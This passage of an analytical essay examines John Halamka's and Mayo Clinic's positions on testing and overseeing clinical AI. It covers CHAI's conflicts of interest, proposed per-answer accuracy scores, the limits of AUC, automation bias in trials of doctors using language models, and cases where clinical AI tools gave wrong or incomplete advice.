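CHAI's critics argue that large institutions are writing rules that suit themselves. The venture capital firm a16z, among others, objected that people from Google, Microsoft and Mayo led the coalition and could control which companies got into the market. Republican members of Congress raised similar concerns in June 2024. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, and Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, called CHAI "a virtual and unethical syndicate" in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. Health Secretary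 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised their article on October 8 and warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

O'Neill and Makary wrongly claimed that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate startups. CHAI has no regulatory power, as Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* points out, and by then it had already dropped its plan for a network of labs. Anderson replied that CHAI's 3,000 members included startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*. Microsoft and Amazon left after the attack, though Anderson said no hospital or other care provider did. O'Neill and Makary didn't say who should test the tools instead.

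The conflict of interest is real, however. CHAI's director of strategy and policy calls the coalition "industry-led" (Orr-Ewing, 2025). Mayo was among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million to it. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Tripathi, who now leads AI implementation at Mayo, sat on CHAI's board as a non-voting federal official until July 2024.

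Halamka wants CHAI's standard to become the community standard of care, which courts use to judge doctors. If he succeeds, a hospital that ignores the standard will run a legal risk even though no law requires it to comply, and a startup whose product doesn't fit the standard will struggle to find customers. This gives CHAI's critics their best argument, which is that the people who draft the standard would have a good deal of power even if nobody calls them regulators.

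### Mayo's double role

Mayo also has a more direct interest, because it both judges AI tools and supplies them. Halamka told KFF that the tools Mayo qualifies for other hospitals include its own. He also said that Gianrico Farrugia, Mayo's chief executive, had set him a target of touching the lives of 4 billion people, about half the world's population, by 2030 through the spread of qualified algorithms. Each approval brings Mayo closer to that target, which counts everyone a tool reaches, whether or not it helps them.

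The commercial side has grown since that interview. Pennic (2026) reported in September, in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*, that Mayo was giving the 12 startups access to clinical data and expertise. According to Vaidya and Hughes, the chatbot Mayo launched in November helps clinicians with diagnosis and care decisions in more than 35 specialties.

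An organization with a stake in a tool can still produce good evidence about it. Mayo developed an algorithm that looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram, and licensed it to Anumana, a company it co-founded. It also tested the algorithm in a trial with 22,641 patients and published the results. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Mayo Clinic*, diagnoses of the condition rose by 32%, or about five extra for every 1,000 patients screened. Outsiders can check that result whatever they think of Mayo's motives. Such a trial would be much harder to run for a chatbot that answers questions in 35 specialties. A hospital that relies on Mayo's judgement should therefore ask how many tools Mayo has turned down, and whether anybody outside Mayo has tested the ones it recommends.

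### A score for every answer

Near the end of the KFF interview, Halamka conceded that cards and ranks are not enough for generative AI. Patients are unlikely to read a model card, and a generative model gives a different answer each time, so "you actually need a score on every single answer". A model card can still include an average, such as the number of unsupported claims per summary. A hospital can use that average to estimate how often to expect a mistake, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether a particular summary contains one.

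He proposed that the National Library of Medicine and industry build a knowledge graph, an idea he called speculative. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, for example that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Software would check every generated answer against the graph and show a confidence level, so that the reader could tell an answer rated 0.9 from one rated 0.1.

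To do this, the software would have to split the answer into separate claims and match each one to the graph, however the model had worded it. It would also need a rule for claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts, which might be inventions or new findings. Then it would have to combine the results into one score. Using the share of correct claims would be dangerous, because an answer with nine true statements and one fatal dose would score 0.9. The score would have to give more weight to claims that could do more harm, much as Mayo's six ranks do for whole tools. If 0.9 is supposed to mean that about nine in ten such answers are right, experts would have to grade many answers to check that.

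Somebody would have to keep the graph up to date. Halamka said in the same interview that a colleague at the National Library of Medicine had found that 60% of what he learned in medical school in the 1980s was wrong, and a graph built from the literature of that time would have given high scores to a lot of it. The literature also can't confirm whether a particular patient has an allergy, and checking the statements in an answer may not reveal important omissions.

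Parts of such a system already exist. Stanford's claim-by-claim check of ChatEHR's summaries comes close, but the researchers did it afterwards and only on a sample. They also had an easier reference to check against, since a patient's record usually holds one value for a lab test on a given day, while studies in the medical literature often disagree. Halamka and Cerrato also mention MedHELM, an open-source framework that the Stanford team uses to evaluate ChatEHR. It tests models on sets of medical tasks, so it has the same limit as a model card.

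## When does he accept generative AI in clinical decisions, and is human review enough?

Halamka now accepts generative AI in clinical decisions, provided that a clinician makes the final decision. This is a change from March 2023, when he told doctors in an interview with the AMA not to depend on ChatGPT "when there is critical thinking or reason". In November 2026, the unit he leads launched a chatbot that helps clinicians reason through complex cases.

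He never opposed the idea in principle. In the same 2023 interview, he said he would love a ChatGPT that had learned from 10 million de-identified patient charts and could tell a doctor how other clinicians had treated similar patients. "We're not there yet," he added.

### How his position changed

By March 25, 2024, Cerrato and Halamka expected large language models to become useful medical assistants eventually, but they warned doctors to keep watching for fabrications (*Large Language Models Inch Their Way Toward Competence*, 2024).

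In February 2025 he told the ViVE conference, "We have to use AI." His reason was that he expects too few caregivers for the number of sick people, because birth rates are low and people are living longer without staying healthy for longer. When the interviewer asked whether not using AI could one day count as malpractice in some cases, he said "Absolutely," according to Southwick.

Neither remark endorsed ChatGPT. Halamka's example for the malpractice forecast was a predictive tool, and at the same event he said generative uses "are harder". The tool was a Mayo algorithm that he said detects pancreatic cancer on scans an average of two years before any human radiologist can see it. He expected such tools to become the standard of care, which courts use to judge malpractice, within a few years. Before that happens, somebody will have to show that patients live longer when the algorithm finds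 their cancer, and that it doesn't lead to too many biopsies in healthy people.

He was still sceptical that August. *The Emperor's New Clothes*, which he wrote with Cerrato, discussed a Microsoft system that solved 80% of a set of difficult diagnostic puzzles, against 20% for doctors. The system had to request each test result, as a doctor would, instead of getting the whole case at once. Cerrato and Halamka objected that the puzzles came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusual diseases and tidy data, while real records contain scanned notes, missing units and contradictions. This is a good objection. They also argued, less convincingly, that a model would probably treat "EGFR < 30", a sign of failing kidneys, as opaque jargon. The abbreviation is common in the medical literature, so a language model has had plenty of chances to learn it.

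In October 2025 Halamka advised hospitals to match a tool's autonomy to the risk of the task, according to healthsystemCIO's *Mayo’s Halamka Advises Matching Degree of AI Autonomy to Workflow Risk Profile* (2025). This extends his 2023 rule about paperwork by allowing a hospital to use a model for suggestions in tasks where it wouldn't let the model act.

### The tool Mayo launched in November 2026

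On November 3, 2026, Mayo Clinic Platform announced its clinical decision support tool, software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient's care. *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* (Pennic, 2026) describes two parts that clinicians use inside the electronic record. The first is a chat tool that runs on a large language model and covers more than 35 specialties. The second is a set of 22 calculators for risk and diagnosis, which clinicians can use by typing or speaking. Mayo's own clinicians and outside organisations in the Platform's programmes for healthcare providers can use the tool.

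The chat has several safeguards that Halamka asked for in 2023. Its answers cite peer-reviewed literature, and Mayo updates it daily with material such as new drug warnings. Gelareh Zadeh, the Platform's chief medical officer, said the tool "does not replace clinical judgment".

Some of the calculators are industry standards, and Mayo investigators developed and validated the others. The chat's answers are harder to check, a point Halamka made about generative AI in 2023. A doctor who has come to trust the calculators may trust the chat more than the evidence warrants. A hospital considering the tool should ask how often the chat gives wrong or incomplete advice, in which specialties, and who graded the answers.

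The chat will also be most useful to a doctor working outside their own field. A family doctor with a question about a rare nerve disorder gains more from it than a neurologist does, but is less able to notice a wrong answer.

### An algorithm with 0.8 against a doctor with 0.6

Halamka doesn't think a tool has to be perfect. In May 2026 he told KFF that if his own AUC were 0.6 and an algorithm's were 0.8, "I'm betting you probably want the algorithm over me".

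AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a doctor or a program separates people who have a condition from people who don't. If we pick one patient at random from each group, the AUC is the probability that the doctor or program correctly picks which one has the condition, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With Halamka's hypothetical numbers, the algorithm would pick the right patient 80 times in 100, and he would do so 60 times.

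He is right in many cases, but a higher AUC doesn't always mean a better decision. When the answer is only yes or no, the AUC is the average of two rates, the share of sick patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared. These invented figures show how two algorithms with the same AUC can differ:

| | Sick patients caught | Healthy patients cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
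| Algorithm A | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Algorithm B | 62% | 98% | 0.80 |

Algorithm A beats the doctor on both counts. Algorithm B raises far fewer false alarms than the doctor but misses more sick patients, so it could be the wrong choice for a deadly disease that is treatable if caught early. An algorithm can also do well on average but fail for a particular group. In February 2025 Halamka described a Mayo algorithm that predicts heart problems well in people with a body mass index (BMI) under 31 and less well in those above 35. He thought it was ethical to use, but only for people with a BMI under 31.

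The comparison doesn't work for a chatbot's free-text answer. An answer about chest pain might name the right disease but recommend the wrong dose and leave out a dangerous drug interaction. Because such answers aren't simply right or wrong, a hospital can't calculate an AUC from them. It could calculate one by asking the chatbot for the probability that each patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and checking those probabilities against the diagnoses. But it would then be using the chatbot as a predictive tool, and a good score wouldn't show that its treatment advice was safe.

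Most of the successes Halamka described to KFF came from predictive AI too. He has a fast heart rhythm and recorded his heartbeat at home with a device that cost about $50. Mayo ran 14 algorithms on the recording, found a fault in his heart's electrical conduction and recommended a cheap daily drug. He says he is cured. His case supports using algorithms to read heart tracings, but we can't learn much about chatbots from it.

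### Is a human nearby enough?

Halamka relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. He told KFF he didn't think Mayo had any AI running "without a human nearby", except perhaps something in the supply chain that orders Band-Aids. "Nearby" could describe a specialist who examines the patient and decides independently, or a tired doctor who accepts whatever is on the screen. Mayo's written rule is stricter for complex tools in urgent or critical situations and requires a qualified clinician to make the decision.

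In their 2026 column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato retold a case that shows why the difference matters. An AI alert at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, indicated that a patient was developing sepsis, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

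Two people were nearby from the start, and one of them treated the alert as an order. The patient was safe because Hart looked at her, was willing to defy a senior colleague and happened to be within earshot of a doctor. Halamka and Cerrato concluded that even the most sophisticated models "are no match for years of clinical experience". One case can't support that conclusion, which is also hard to reconcile with Halamka's remark the same year that patients would prefer the algorithm to him. The alert may have been a poor one, since a hospital's software should take into account that a patient is on dialysis.

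Disagreeing with software can also be time-consuming. Halamka told KFF that he had met the heads of radiology departments in Dublin a few months earlier, and that they hated AI. They described a hypothetical tool that is right in 95% of the cases it flags. In the other 5%, radiologists would have to document why they disagreed, in case of a lawsuit, and the department heads said the time this takes outweighs the benefit of the good advice.

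Taken literally, this requires a lot of paperwork. If each correct flag saved one minute, documenting a disagreement would have to take more than 19 minutes to outweigh the gain (95 ÷ 5). But a radiologist who has to read the whole scan anyway may save only a few seconds when the software is right, and then a minute or two of documentation would outweigh the gain. Halamka's complaint was that medicine allows AI no margin of error. I expect the larger danger is that radiologists will stop disagreeing, because agreement requires no explanation.

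Cerrato and Halamka had worried about this kind of deference in August 2025. They cited a survey of over 600 people by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. Gerlich found lower critical thinking skills among participants aged 17 to 25 and examined how this related to their AI use. Cerrato and Halamka took this as a sign that overreliance on chatbots makes people mentally lazy. A survey can't establish that, because people who already dislike hard thinking may be the ones who turn to chatbots.

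Experiments give better evidence. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so the doctors' judgement added nothing measurable. However, the trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

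That trial doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

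These doctors had all taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Halamka told KFF that he worries about medical schools that don't teach students to judge whether an AI is credible. He is right that schools should teach this, but the Pakistani result suggests that training won't be enough. Both trials used written cases, though, and a doctor with a real patient in the room may notice things that a written case leaves out, as Hart did.

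### The case for trusting the software more

The alternative to an imperfect model is often a doctor who also makes mistakes. Halamka told KFF that human doctors and nurses "have an amazing level of error". Travis Zack, the chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, which sells a medical search tool, makes the same argument in an episode that Practical AI in Healthcare summarises with the line "Doctors hallucinate too". A doctor with 20 patients and no time to look things up relies on intuition, and can make the same kinds of mistakes as a language model. Zack has a commercial interest in this argument, but he also thinks a human should take the last step of a decision.

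Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed the visits found that clinicians with a language-model assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study.

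The assistant reversed the order used in most of Halamka's examples. The clinician recorded a decision first, and the software raised an alarm if it found a problem. A clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the software's output, which may make blind agreement less likely. A hospital could try the same order with a chatbot by asking doctors to record their own view before they see its answer.

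Halamka's argument about staff shortages also weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because a health system with too few clinicians to treat everybody also has too few to check everything the software produces. In February 2025 he asked what people would prefer in a place with no doctors, "nothing, or an algorithm that is imperfect?" Such a place would also have nobody nearby to review the algorithm's output.

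Utah is testing one way to reduce review gradually. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

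This is close to what Halamka recommended in October 2025, since the autonomy is high but the risk is low. The patient numbers suit acne better than most of medicine. If none of the first 100 patients has a particular bad outcome, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if none of the first 500 has it. Those rates may be acceptable for a rash from a cream but would be far too high for fatal bleeding from a blood thinner, so a riskier drug would need many more patients at each stage.

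### Patients who ask a chatbot on their own

Many patients already use AI without a clinician. In their 2026 column *Can Patients Trust Chatbots to Manage and Interpret Their Medical Data?*, Halamka and Cerrato cite an estimate that a third of US adults use AI for health advice and that about 40% of those, or roughly one adult in eight, have uploaded personal medical information. They warn that the federal privacy rules that bind hospitals don't cover most of these chatbots.

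Halamka thinks people trust language models too much. In May 2026 he told KFF the output is so compelling that people feel good about it even when it is completely false. It also arrives immediately, while a family doctor might take days to reply. He proposes giving every answer an accuracy score, but no such score exists yet.

In his 2026 column on oversight, Halamka gives the example of a relative who had previously had a caesarean section and whose baby was now in the breech position, bottom or feet first. She asked him about the risks of a vaginal birth. Using tools without AI, he assembled a matched cohort, a group of past patients who resembled her. It showed five times the risk of death or serious illness for the baby. She also asked a language model. Its answer was that US doctors lack training in breech births and that the right doctor would markedly reduce the risk. She found a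 well-trained clinician and went ahead. Her uterus ruptured, and she needed more transfused blood than any other patient at the hospital that month. She and the baby recovered.

The story is alarming but proves very little. The cohort measured the risk to the baby, but the mother came to harm. A uterus can rupture along an old caesarean scar even with an excellent doctor, so the rupture doesn't show that the model was wrong about training. The model's advice does seem incomplete, because the conclusion Halamka quotes deals with the breech position and not the scar. His own fivefold figure is also incomplete without the baseline risk. Five times 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 200, which some parents would accept, while five times 1 in 50 is 1 in 10. The case does illustrate how persuasive a chatbot can be, since the mother had a doctor in the family with data from similar patients and still chose the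 option that the model had made sound safer.

A larger experiment suggests that too much trust is only part of the problem. Halamka and Cerrato describe a study in which people used one of three language models to diagnose 10 medical scenarios. They identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the scenarios directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues, who ran it, found that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Some participants left out important details, and others didn't pick up the right answer when it appeared in the model's response, which is closer to too little trust than too much. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

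The same column reports a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for personal medical questions, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The service did worst on the mildest and the most serious problems. In 52% of the emergency cases, including a dangerous complication of diabetes and impending respiratory failure, it told the patient to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. A patient who was about to leave for the hospital could die from following that advice, though it would do little harm to one who would otherwise have stayed at home.
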